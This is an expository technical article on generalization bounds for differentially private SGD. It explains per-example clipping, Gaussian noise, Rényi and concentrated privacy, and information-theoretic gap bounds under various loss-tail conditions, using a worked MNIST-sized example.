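# Generalization bounds for differentially private SGD: from privacy noise to the gap between training and population loss

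## What DP-SGD does and what a generalization bound says

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains machine-learning models so that the finished model depends only slightly on any one training example. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each using a small batch of examples. DP-SGD also limits how far a single example can push the parameters and adds random noise to every step. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) developed the version that most later work builds on in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. They wanted to protect people whose records are in training sets, even against an attacker who has the trained parameters and knows exactly how the training ran.

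A model usually does better on its training data than on new data, because it has partly fitted itself to accidents of the training examples. Limiting the influence of each example also helps reduce this overfitting. A generalization bound is an upper limit on how much worse the model does on new data than on training data. For DP-SGD, the bound depends on the training settings, mainly the amount of noise and the number of examples.

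In September 2025, Google openly released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained with DP-SGD from the first step. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, ran DP-SGD for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 text sequences and found no memorized training text in their tests. The noise lowered the model's quality. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2, against 39.8 for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes JAX Privacy, the open-source library used for that run, as actively maintained and also suited to private fine-tuning. Google trains language models for its Android keyboard with DP-FTRL, a relative of DP-SGD that correlates the noise across steps. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, cut the privacy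 budget of one such model to a third of its predecessor's without slowing users' typing.

### One step, part by part

The training set holds $n$ examples $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$. The vector $w$ collects the model's parameters, and the loss $\ell(w,Z)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $w$ does on example $Z$. Step $t$ starts from the current parameters $W_{t-1}$ and a batch $\mathcal{B}_t$ of $b$ examples. For each example in the batch, DP-SGD computes the gradient

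$$g_i=\nabla_w\,\ell(W_{t-1},Z_i),$$

the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. Ordinary training needs only the average of these over the batch. DP-SGD needs every one separately, because it then clips each to length at most $K$:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert/K)}.$$

With a clipping threshold of $K=1$, a gradient of length 0.4 is unchanged, and one of length 5 is scaled down to length 1 in the same direction. Gradients have no built-in maximum length, so without clipping a single example could move the model arbitrarily far. Engineers also clip gradients in ordinary training, where they can clip the batch average. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately because replacing one example in a batch of size $b$ then changes the average by at most $2K/b$, whereas it could change a clipped average by as much as $2K$.

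Next come the sum, the noise and the division by the batch size:

$$\tilde g_t=\frac1b\Big(\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_t}\bar g_i+zK\,\xi_t\Big),\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Replacing one example swaps one vector of length at most $K$ in the sum for another, so the sum changes by at most $2K$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zK$ in every coordinate obscures this change. The clipping norm $K$ and the division by $b$ scale the change and the noise equally, so the noise multiplier $z$ sets the privacy of the step. A larger batch makes the update more useful because it spreads the same noise over more gradients.

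Finally the parameters move against the noisy average, at a learning rate $\eta$:

$$W_t=\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal W}\big(W_{t-1}-\eta\,\tilde g_t\big).$$

The optional projection step moves parameters that have left an allowed region $\mathcal W$ to the nearest point in it. Abadi and colleagues do not use this step. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (Wang, Gao and Calmon, 2021) includes it because one part of the analysis requires a region of finite diameter $D$.

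DP-SGD adds noise at every step rather than once at the end. Abadi and colleagues considered adding it only to the final parameters, but for a deep network nobody has a usable estimate of how much those parameters depend on one example, so the noise would have to cover the worst case and would ruin the model. Within a single step, clipping sets a known limit on how much one example can affect the update.

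### A standing example and a warning about σ

Our running example makes exactly one pass over a dataset as large as the training set of MNIST, a classic collection of handwritten digits, in fixed batches that do not overlap.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | number of training examples | 60,000 |
| $b$ | batch size | 600 |
| $T$ | number of steps | 100 |
| $K$ | clipping norm | 1 |
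| $z$ | noise multiplier | 10 |
| $\eta$ | learning rate | open until a bound needs it |
| $D$ | diameter of the allowed parameter region | open until a bound needs it |
| $\sigma$ | sub-Gaussian constant of the loss | depends on the loss |

The loss under study is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 when the model misclassifies an example and 0 otherwise. This loss is flat almost everywhere, so training uses the gradient of a smooth substitute instead. The bound can still apply to the 0–1 loss, whichever loss is used for training, because Wang and colleagues do not restrict the update direction.

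In this run, the noise added to the summed gradient has standard deviation 10 per coordinate, while changing one example moves the sum by at most 2. Dividing by 600 reduces these to about 0.017 and 0.0033. In a network with a million parameters, the noise vector in one step then has length about 17, while the average clipped gradient has length at most 1.

Papers use $\sigma$ for different quantities, so copying its value from one formula into another can give a plausible but wrong answer. In Wang and colleagues, $\sigma$ is the sub-Gaussian constant of the loss, which means that the loss's random fluctuations have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. In Abadi and colleagues, and in *From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026), it is the noise multiplier, written $z$ here. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and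 Steinke, 2016) uses it for the standard deviation of the noise itself, which is $zK$ for a DP-SGD step.

A related mistake is to ignore the scale of the noise. Wang and colleagues state their DP-SGD results for noise of standard deviation 1 on the averaged gradient, which means $zK/b=1$. In the standing example $zK/b$ is 1/60, so applying their formulas without rescaling overstates the noise by a factor of sixty.

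### Two risks, a gap and an excess

Suppose the examples are independent draws from some distribution $\mu$. The empirical risk is the average loss on the training set, and the population risk is the expected loss on a fresh draw:

$$L_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(w,Z_i),\qquad L_\mu(w)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mu}\big[\ell(w,Z)\big].$$

The generalization gap of the trained model is $L_\mu(W_T)-L_S(W_T)$. Its excess population risk is $L_\mu(W_T)-\min_{w\in\mathcal W}L_\mu(w)$, the difference between its population loss and the lowest population loss that any allowed parameters achieve.

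A model can have a small gap and still perform badly. Suppose the task is to classify images into ten equally common classes. A model that always answers "seven" is wrong on about 90% of both training images and new ones. With 60,000 training images, chance alone produces a gap of only about 0.001. Another model that gets 1% of its training images and 5% of new ones wrong has a much larger gap, 0.04, but is far more accurate. If the best allowed parameters reach a population error of 0.02, the excess population risk is 0.88 for the model that always answers "seven" and 0.03 for the more accurate one.

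As the noise multiplier $z$ in DP-SGD grows without limit, the noise overwhelms the gradients and the final parameters stop depending on the data. The expected gap between training and population loss falls to zero, but the model's predictions are no better than guesses. A bound on the gap therefore has to be read alongside the training error. Adding the two gives an upper bound on the population risk, which is vacuous for a 0–1 loss if it is 1 or more, because the risk can't exceed 1 anyway.

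### On average, or for the model at hand

Some bounds limit the expected gap,

$$\mathbb E\big[L_\mu(W_T)-L_S(W_T)\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the draw of the training set and over all randomness in the training. The bounds of Wang and colleagues are of this kind. A high-probability bound instead states that, with probability at least 95%, say, the model from one run satisfies the limit. Lampert and colleagues prove bounds of this kind. (They use the letter $\delta$ for the failure probability and also for the privacy parameter below; the two have nothing to do with each other.)

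A small expected gap does not guarantee a small gap in a single run, which matters to anyone who trains a model only once. If the gap is 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and 0.5 in the remaining run, the expected gap is only 0.005. Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel. If half of all runs had a gap of 0.1 and the other half a gap of −0.1, the expected gap would be zero. Markov's inequality, which is usually used to turn an average into a statement about single runs, does not apply directly because it requires a nonnegative quantity and the gap can be negative. However, expectation bounds tend to have simpler proofs and smaller constants.

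### Four ways to state privacy

Two datasets are replace-one neighbours if they have equal size and differ in exactly one example. Let $M$ be a randomized procedure, such as a whole training run. It satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for all neighbours $S$ and $S'$ and every set $O$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in O]+\delta.$$

The guarantee is called pure when $\delta=0$ and approximate when $\delta>0$. Under pure privacy with $\varepsilon=0.1$, swapping one person's record raises the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5%. With $\varepsilon=2$, the swap can multiply that probability by up to 7.4. A positive $\delta$ allows rare outcomes to exceed these limits, and Abadi and colleagues recommend keeping $\delta$ below $1/n$.

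Mironov (2017), in *Renyi Differential Privacy*, replaced the worst-case ratio with an average. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$ between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_\alpha(P\Vert Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\,\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the outcomes where the two distributions differ most. As $\alpha$ tends to infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which pure differential privacy bounds. A procedure satisfies $(\alpha,\varepsilon)$-Rényi differential privacy (RDP) if $D_\alpha(M(S)\Vert M(S'))\le\varepsilon$ for all neighbouring datasets $S$ and $S'$. Bun and Steinke define $\rho$-zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) by requiring $D_\alpha(M(S)\Vert M(S'))\le\rho\,\alpha$ for all such pairs and every $\alpha>1$.

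Pure $\varepsilon$-privacy implies $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$-zCDP, and $\rho$-zCDP implies approximate privacy for every $\delta>0$, with $\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\log(1/\delta)}$. However, a single $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pair with $\delta>0$ does not imply any Rényi guarantee.

Adding noise to a computed quantity is the standard way to get any of these. Let $f$ be a function of the data that changes by at most $\Delta$, its sensitivity, between neighbours. The Gaussian mechanism releases $f(S)$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, and it satisfies $\rho$-zCDP with

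$$\rho=\frac{\Delta^2}{2s^2}.$$

Gaussian noise never gives pure privacy. For a single number, the logarithm of the ratio between the two outcome densities at $x$ is $\Delta x/s^2-\Delta^2/(2s^2)$, which grows with $x$, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds it for every $x$. The Laplace mechanism instead uses noise with density proportional to $e^{-\lvert x\rvert/\lambda}$. Its log-ratio is $(\lvert x\rvert-\lvert x-\Delta\rvert)/\lambda$, which is at most $\Delta/\lambda$, so the release is purely private with $\varepsilon=\Delta/\lambda$. But adding Laplace noise to a vector requires a limit on the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. For a gradient of Euclidean length $K$ in $d$ dimensions, the absolute values of the coordinates can sum to as much as $K\sqrt d$, so DP-SGD normally uses Gaussian noise.

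A DP-SGD step is a Gaussian mechanism with $\Delta=2K$ and $s=zK$, which gives $\rho=2/z^2$, or 0.02 in the standing example. RDP and zCDP are attractive for runs of many steps because the total $\rho$ is at most the sum of the steps' $\rho$. In the standing run, however, each example enters only one step. Earlier steps do not use it, and later steps only process that step's output together with other people's data, which does not increase $\rho$. The entire run therefore satisfies 0.02-zCDP. If one example took part in all 100 steps, the same noise would give only 2-zCDP.

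The reported $\varepsilon$ also depends on the privacy accounting method. At $\delta=10^{-5}$, Bun and Steinke's conversion turns $\rho=0.02$ into $\varepsilon\approx0.98$, while a sharper conversion in *Truncated Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms of RDP* (2023) gives about 0.79 for the same run. Abadi and colleagues had found a larger difference. For 10,000 steps at noise multiplier 4, with each step using a random 1% of the data, the best general composition theorem gave $\varepsilon\approx9.34$, and their own method, which tracked the Gaussian noise more closely, gave 1.26. A generalization bound that starts from $\rho$ or from the noise itself avoids this looseness.

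Published values may also use a different definition of neighbouring datasets. Abadi and colleagues add or remove an example instead of replacing it, and the VaultGemma team's accounting zeroes out one example's contribution. Under either definition, the sum of clipped gradients changes by at most $K$ instead of $2K$. In the standing example, this lowers $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.005 without any change in the training.

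### Measuring how far two distributions differ

Privacy definitions compare the outcomes of training on two neighbouring datasets. Generalization depends on a slightly different comparison. Let $Z'$ be a fresh example that played no part in training. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[L_\mu(W_T)-L_S(W_T)\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\mathbb E\,\ell(W_T,Z')-\mathbb E\,\ell(W_T,Z_i)\Big).$$

If $W_T$ were independent of $Z_i$, the pair $(W_T,Z_i)$ would have the same distribution as $(W_T,Z')$ and the $i$-th term would be zero. The gap therefore comes from the difference between these two distributions. A bound needs a measure of the distance between them and a condition on the loss ensuring that a small distance produces only a small difference in expected loss.

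Three measures are used most. The last column applies them to one step of the running example. In the worst case, that step compares two Gaussians with standard deviation 10 and means 2 apart.

| Measure of $P$ against $Q$ | Definition | Intuition | Worst single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | $\int P\log(P/Q)$ | average evidence against $Q$ in one draw from $P$ | 0.020 |
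| Total variation | $\tfrac12\int\lvert P-Q\rvert$ | largest disagreement about the probability of any event | 0.080 |
| Chi-squared divergence | $\int P^2/Q-1$ | variance of the ratio $P/Q$ over draws from $Q$ | 0.041 |

Total variation never exceeds 1, while Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergence can be infinite. This happens, for instance, when the noise has a hard cutoff, so that some outcomes are possible under $P$ but impossible under $Q$. However, using total variation requires a stronger assumption about the loss. Wang and colleagues pair total variation with a bounded loss, Kullback–Leibler divergence with a sub-Gaussian loss, and chi-squared divergence with a loss of finite variance.

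The mutual information $I(W;Z_i)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the joint distribution of $W$ and $Z_i$ from the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero exactly when the model contains no information about the example. By the data-processing inequality, if $U$ influences $Y$ only through $X$, then $I(U;Y)\le I(U;X)$, so further computation on $X$ cannot create information about $U$. In a single pass through the data, the steps after $t$ use $W_t$ and fresh examples, so the final model contains no more information about the example used at step $t$ than $W_t$ does.

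### The order of work

Finding a bound for a particular run starts with checking the loss, because a bound that assumes a bounded loss does not apply to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which has no upper limit. Next, one chooses whether to derive the bound from the run's privacy parameters alone or from the noise in each step. The order of the data also needs checking, because many of the sharper results hold only if each example is used in only one step, and random sampling or repeated passes can invalidate them. One can then compute the bound, with $z$, $K$ and $b$ converted to the conventions of the theorem in use, and compare it with the measured gap, which is the error on held-out data minus the error on the training set.

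## Step one: which assumption the loss satisfies

A bound on the generalization gap needs a condition on the loss because, without one, a model that depends only slightly on its training examples can still have a large gap. Suppose the probability of some rare mistake is 0.001 lower on a training example than on a fresh one. If the mistake adds 1 to the loss, the gap is 0.001, but if it adds 10,000, the gap is 10.

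### From information to a gap

Fix one training example $Z_i$. Let $P$ be the joint distribution of the trained model $W$ and $Z_i$, and let $Q$ be the distribution of the same random model paired with a fresh example. The example contributes

$$g_i=\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\mathbb E_P[\ell]$$

to the expected gap, which is the average of $g_1,\dots,g_n$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the mutual information $I(W;Z_i)$.

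The Donsker–Varadhan formula rewrites that divergence as a maximum over functions:

$$D(P\Vert Q)=\sup_F\Big\{\mathbb E_P[F]-\log\mathbb E_Q\big[e^{F}\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $F$ ranges over all functions of the model and the example for which the last expectation is finite. Any particular $F$ therefore gives a lower limit on the divergence. Take $F=-\tau\ell$ with a number $\tau>0$ to be chosen later. Splitting the loss into its mean under $Q$ and its fluctuation around that mean gives

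$$I(W;Z_i)\ \ge\ \tau g_i-\log\mathbb E_Q\Big[e^{-\tau(\ell-\mathbb E_Q[\ell])}\Big].$$

Nothing so far restricts the loss beyond having finite averages. The last term still needs an upper limit, and this is where sub-Gaussianity enters. A random variable $X$ is sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma$ if $\log\mathbb E[e^{\tau(X-\mathbb E X)}]\le\tau^2\sigma^2/2$ for every real $\tau$. If the loss satisfies this under $Q$, then

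$$I(W;Z_i)\ \ge\ \tau g_i-\tfrac12\tau^2\sigma^2 .$$

The right-hand side is largest at $\tau=g_i/\sigma^2$, where it equals $g_i^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Hence $g_i\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2 I(W;Z_i)}$. If $g_i$ is negative, the choice $F=+\tau\ell$ gives the same limit on its size. Averaging over the examples yields the individual-sample bound that Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019) proved in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*:

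$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)\big]\Big|\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,I(W;Z_i)} .$$

The proof uses the sub-Gaussian condition once, under $Q$, where the example is fresh, so it requires no tail condition on the losses of examples the model has already fitted.

An older version treats the dataset as a whole. The argument goes back to Russo and Zou's *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015), a study of the bias that arises when an analyst looks at the data before deciding which result to report. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended it from finitely many candidate models to infinitely many. The average of $n$ independent losses fluctuates less than one loss does, and its sub-Gaussian constant is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The same steps, with the whole training set $S$ in place of $Z_i$,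 give

$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)\big]\Big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,I(W;S)} .$$

The individual-sample bound is never larger than the bound that uses $I(W;S)$. By the chain rule, $I(W;S)$ is the sum of the information between $W$ and each example, given the earlier examples. The examples are independent, so conditioning on the earlier ones can only raise each term, and $\sum_i I(W;Z_i)\le I(W;S)$. Because the square root is concave, the average of the roots is at most the root of the average.

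The difference can be infinite. If the model is the mean of continuous training data, then $I(W;S)=\infty$ because the data determine the mean exactly. But for Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions, the mutual information between the mean and any single data point is only $\tfrac d2\log\tfrac{n}{n-1}$ nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

In the running example, the final model contains at most 0.02 nats of information about each training example, which is the worst-case divergence of a single step. The 0–1 loss has $\sigma=\tfrac12$, so the bound is $\sqrt{2\cdot\tfrac14\cdot0.02}=0.1$. Averaged over runs, the error rate on new data is at most ten percentage points above the training error. The value 0.02 is a trial value for comparing conditions on the loss, and later sections sharpen it.

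### A fixed model or a random one

The proof above requires the loss to be sub-Gaussian when the model and the fresh example are both random. Xu and Raginsky instead assume that, for every fixed $w$, the loss $\ell(w,Z)$ is sub-Gaussian over random examples, with the same $\sigma$ for all $w$. Their proof then infers that the loss is also sub-Gaussian when $w$ is random, which does not follow in general.

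Bu and colleagues give a counterexample with $\ell(w,z)=w+z$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian. For any fixed $w$, the loss is a Gaussian shifted by a constant, so it is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=1$. But if $w$ follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, then the loss has no mean either and so cannot be sub-Gaussian.

The theorem still holds with a small change to the proof, which is to apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the centred function $F=\tau\,(L_\mu(w)-\ell(w,z))$. For each fixed $w$, the average of $e^F$ over fresh examples is at most $e^{\tau^2\sigma^2/2}$, and this bound still holds after averaging over $w$. Under $P$ the average of $F$ is $\tau g_i$, because the model has the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so either condition is enough.

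A loss with a fixed range satisfies both assumptions. A loss whose fluctuations grow with the size of the weights fails the one that must hold for every fixed $w$ if the weights are unrestricted, even if training practically never produces large weights. The weights are normally unrestricted in DP-SGD without the projection step, since Gaussian noise can in principle move them any distance.

### Total variation and chi-squared

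Two of the pairings that Wang and colleagues use remain: total variation with a bounded loss, and chi-squared divergence with a finite variance. Total variation between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference in expectation that any function with values between 0 and 1 can show. A loss between 0 and $A$ is $A$ times such a function, so

$$|g_i|\le A\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

For chi-squared divergence, write the difference in expected loss as an average under $Q$:

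$$-g_i=\mathbb E_Q\Big[\Big(\frac PQ-1\Big)\big(\ell-\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\big)\Big].$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds $|g_i|$ by the product of the standard deviations of $\ell$ and $P/Q$ under $Q$. The standard deviation of $P/Q$ is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so $|g_i|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q(\ell)\,\chi^2(P\Vert Q)}$.

The table applies all three to the 0–1 loss for the worst single step, at the default noise multiplier and at a much smaller one. It sets the variance to 1/4, the maximum for a 0–1 loss.

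| Measure | Condition on the loss | Limit on $\lvert g_i\rvert$ | $z=10$ | $z=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma$ | $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 I}$ | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| Total variation | between 0 and $A$ | $A\cdot\mathrm{TV}$ | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| Chi-squared | finite variance | $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\cdot\chi^2}$ | 0.101 | 3.66 |

At $z=1$, only total variation gives a value below 1. The chi-squared divergence between two Gaussians grows exponentially with the square of their distance. Total variation also gives a bound at least as tight as Kullback–Leibler whenever $\sigma$ comes from the range of the loss. A loss between 0 and $A$ has $\sigma=A/2$, so Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{I/2}$, implies $A\cdot\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2I}$.

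Wang and colleagues conclude that total variation gives the tightest of the three bounds for DP-SGD with Gaussian noise, and chi-squared the loosest. That ranking assumes the loss has the largest variance its range allows. A classifier that errs on 5% of new examples has a 0–1 loss with standard deviation 0.22, well below the maximum of 0.5. At $z=10$ the chi-squared bound then falls to 0.044, about half the total-variation bound. Total variation is the better choice when little is known about the loss beyond its range, but chi-squared can be tighter when the error rate is small and there is a lot of noise.

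Chi-squared divergence needs the weakest assumption, that the loss has finite variance, which can hold even when the loss is unbounded and not sub-Gaussian. The advantage of Kullback–Leibler divergence is its chain rule, which makes it possible to analyze training that uses the same example in several steps.

### Testing a loss

**0–1 loss.** By Hoeffding's lemma, any random variable with values between $a$ and $b$ is sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma=(b-a)/2$. The 0–1 loss therefore has $\sigma=\tfrac12$ for every dataset and every network. So does top-5 error, which counts a mistake when the correct class is not among the model's five best guesses.

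**Capped cross-entropy.** Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Capping it at 4 treats every probability below $e^{-4}$, about 1.8%, as 1.8%. The loss then lies between 0 and 4, so $\sigma=2$. With the trial value of 0.02 nats, the Kullback–Leibler bound is 0.4 and the total-variation bound is 0.32. For comparison, a model that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. Both bounds are proportional to the cap, but lowering it hides how badly the model does on its most confident mistakes. The empirical risk used with the bound must have the same cap.

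Without a cap, no single $\sigma$ works for cross-entropy across all models. For a linear classifier with two classes, label $y=\pm1$ and logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, multiplying $w$ by 10 multiplies the loss on a badly misclassified example by about 10. So for any $\sigma$, the loss fluctuates more than $\sigma$ allows when $w$ is large enough.

Restricting the parameters to a bounded region makes the condition hold, but the resulting bound can be too large to be useful. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so its length is at most 28. If $w$ has length at most 1, which corresponds to a region of diameter $D=2$, the logistic loss lies between 0 and about 28, and $\sigma=14$. The bound is then $14\sqrt{2\cdot0.02}=2.8$, while a classifier that gives both classes probability one half has a loss of only 0.69. For deep networks the range is usually much larger,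 because the output can grow with the product of the weights in successive layers.

**Squared loss with Gaussian data.** Bu and colleagues work this case out in full. The data have standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates, the model $w$ estimates their mean, and the loss is $\lVert w-Z\rVert^2$. Even for a fixed $w$, the upper tail of this loss is too heavy to be sub-Gaussian. But an upper bound on the gap uses the loss's moment generating function only at negative arguments, so only the lower tail matters. A squared distance cannot fall below zero, and its lower tail is light enough. For the sample mean, their bound is close to $s^2d\sqrt{2/n}$.

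The true gap in this example is $2s^2d/n$. With $n=60{,}000$ the bound is about 170 times too large, even though its value of $I(W;Z_i)$ is exact. The bound is loose because it takes the square root of the information, so it falls only like $1/\sqrt n$ while the information falls like $1/n$. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (Wu, Manton et al., 2023) uses the same example to show that individual-sample bounds are not tight in general. Under an extra assumption on the loss and the data, known as the central condition, it obtains bounds that decrease at the same rate as the mutual information.

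### Clipping limits the update, not the loss

Clipping gradients in DP-SGD does not limit the loss. An image with a loss of 50 still has a loss of 50 after DP-SGD has clipped its gradient. Clipping helps to limit only the information that the model can hold about the image, not the factor $\sigma$ that multiplies this information. Wang and colleagues likewise assume bounded gradients and a condition on the loss separately. In their general theorem, the assumption of bounded gradients affects only the rate at which later noise erases information about earlier examples. Clipping also does not make the loss Lipschitz in the weights, a property that stability arguments often assume.

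The Donsker–Varadhan argument also shows that the bound can cover the 0–1 loss when training uses a different loss, because the argument makes no assumption about how the model was trained. The same limit on the information applies to capped cross-entropy or top-5 error without retraining.

Bu and colleagues tried such a bound in a small experiment. They fitted a classifier to two-dimensional data by minimizing the logistic loss, repeated the training on 5,000 independent datasets, and estimated $I(W;Z_i)$ from the resulting pairs of models and examples. The bound for the 0–1 loss fell with $n$ in much the same way as the measured gap. Direct estimation works for a handful of weights, but it quickly becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. For a network with a million weights, we must instead derive an upper bound on $I(W;Z_i)$ from the noise.

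The empirical risk added to the bound has to use the same loss as the bound. Adding a 0–1 gap of 0.1 to a training cross-entropy of 0.3 gives a meaningless number.

### Losses with heavier tails

When the sub-Gaussian condition fails, the inequality that precedes it in the proof still holds. One then needs another limit on the term $\log\mathbb E_Q[e^{-\tau(\ell-\mathbb E_Q[\ell])}]$. If some convex function $\psi(\tau)$ limits it for every $\tau$ in an allowed interval, then

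$$g_i\le\inf_{\tau}\frac{I(W;Z_i)+\psi(\tau)}{\tau},$$

which is the general form of Bu and colleagues' theorem. The sub-Gaussian case is $\psi(\tau)=\sigma^2\tau^2/2$.

**Sub-exponential and sub-gamma losses.** The tails of a sub-exponential loss fall at least as fast as $e^{-x/c}$ for some scale $c$. Squared Gaussians are of this kind. Such losses satisfy a sub-gamma condition, $\psi(\tau)=\sigma^2\tau^2/(2(1-c\tau))$ for $\tau<1/c$, and the minimization gives

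$$g_i\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(W;Z_i)}+c\,I(W;Z_i).$$

With $\sigma=c=1$ and 0.02 nats of information, the bound is 0.22 instead of 0.20. The extra term matters only when the information is large. Russo and Zou's analysis also covers the sub-exponential case.

**A finite second moment.** Cross-entropy, squared loss and the 0–1 loss are never negative, and for such losses a much weaker condition gives an upper limit on the gap. For every $y\ge0$, $e^{-y}\le1-y+y^2/2$. Setting $y=\tau\ell$, averaging under $Q$ and using $\log(1+x)\le x$ gives $\psi(\tau)=\tau^2\,\mathbb E_Q[\ell^2]/2$. The second moment of the loss on fresh data takes the place of $\sigma^2$:

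$$g_i\le\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E_Q[\ell^2]\;I(W;Z_i)} .$$

This limits only how far the population risk can exceed the empirical risk, which is usually the direction of interest.

Raw cross-entropy satisfies the second-moment condition in many DP-SGD runs, and clipping helps indirectly by limiting how far the gradients move the weights. Over $T$ steps, the clipped gradients can move the weights by at most $\eta TK$, and the rest of the change from the starting point is Gaussian noise. With bounded inputs and ReLU units, the cross-entropy grows no faster than a polynomial in the weights. A polynomial in Gaussian variables has finite moments of every order, so the second moment of the loss is finite, though it may be very large.

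For the 0–1 loss, the result is also sharper than the range-based bound. Since $\ell^2=\ell$, the second moment is the error rate on new data, which equals the training error $r$ plus the gap $g$, so $g\le\sqrt{2(r+g)I}$. With a training error of 3% and the trial value $I=0.02$ nats, solving for $g$ gives a gap of at most 0.06, compared with 0.1 from the range-based bound. The calculation needs no held-out data.

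Wang and Mao (2024), in *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information*, prove a related result for examples drawn in pairs, where a coin toss decides which member of each pair goes into training. They measure the information that the difference between the two losses carries about the toss, which is at most $\log 2$. Their bound also contains the second moment of the loss difference, so it shrinks when the two losses are usually close. Only the difference has to be bounded, a weaker requirement than a bounded loss. If the training loss is always zero, the bound loses its square root and the gap is at most the average information divided by $\log 2$, but DP-SGD's noise makes a loss of exactly zero unlikely.

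**A lower moment.** If the second moment is infinite but $M=\mathbb E_Q[\ell^p]$ is finite for some $p$ between 1 and 2, the inequality $e^{-y}\le1-y+y^p$ leads by the same route to

$$g_i\le 2\,M^{1/p}\,I(W;Z_i)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

If the information per example falls like $1/n$, the bound falls like $n^{-(p-1)/p}$. For $p=1.5$ that is $n^{-1/3}$. With 60,000 examples, $n^{-1/3}$ is about 0.026, compared with 0.004 for $n^{-1/2}$.

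*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi et al., 2025) obtains the same rate for a tilted training average, which gives large losses less weight. The analysis uses a negative tilt, so the tilted average never exceeds the ordinary one. An upper bound on the population risk minus the tilted average is therefore also an upper bound on the population risk minus the ordinary average.

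**Sub-Weibull losses.** A variable is sub-Weibull with parameter $\theta$ if, for some scale $k$, the probability that it exceeds $x$ is at most $2e^{-(x/k)^\theta}$. Setting $\theta=2$ gives the sub-Gaussian case, and $\theta=1$ gives the sub-exponential case. For $\theta<1$, the exponential average in the Donsker–Varadhan formula can be infinite for every positive multiple of the variable.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show what can then go wrong. They draw $n$ independent values from a Weibull distribution with $\theta<1$, then report the largest with probability $1/\log n$ and a random one otherwise. As $n$ grows, the mutual information between the data and the choice of value stays below a constant, but the expected reported value grows without limit. For $\theta=\tfrac12$, increasing $n$ from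 $60{,}000$ to $10^{12}$ raises the information only from 0.70 to 0.84 nats, while the expected gap between the reported value and the true mean grows from about 12 to about 29.

This example concerns a procedure that seeks large values, such as training a language model to maximize a learned reward. When a model instead minimizes a nonnegative loss such as cross-entropy, its loss on a training example cannot fall below zero, so the Weibull example does not undermine the second-moment bound. It would apply to a loss with no lower limit, such as a negated reward.

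As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues replace mutual information with a quantity based on the Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$. For a value selected from sub-Weibull data, their limit on its expected size is proportional to

$$2^{1/\theta}\,(I_\alpha+C)^{1/\theta}+2,$$

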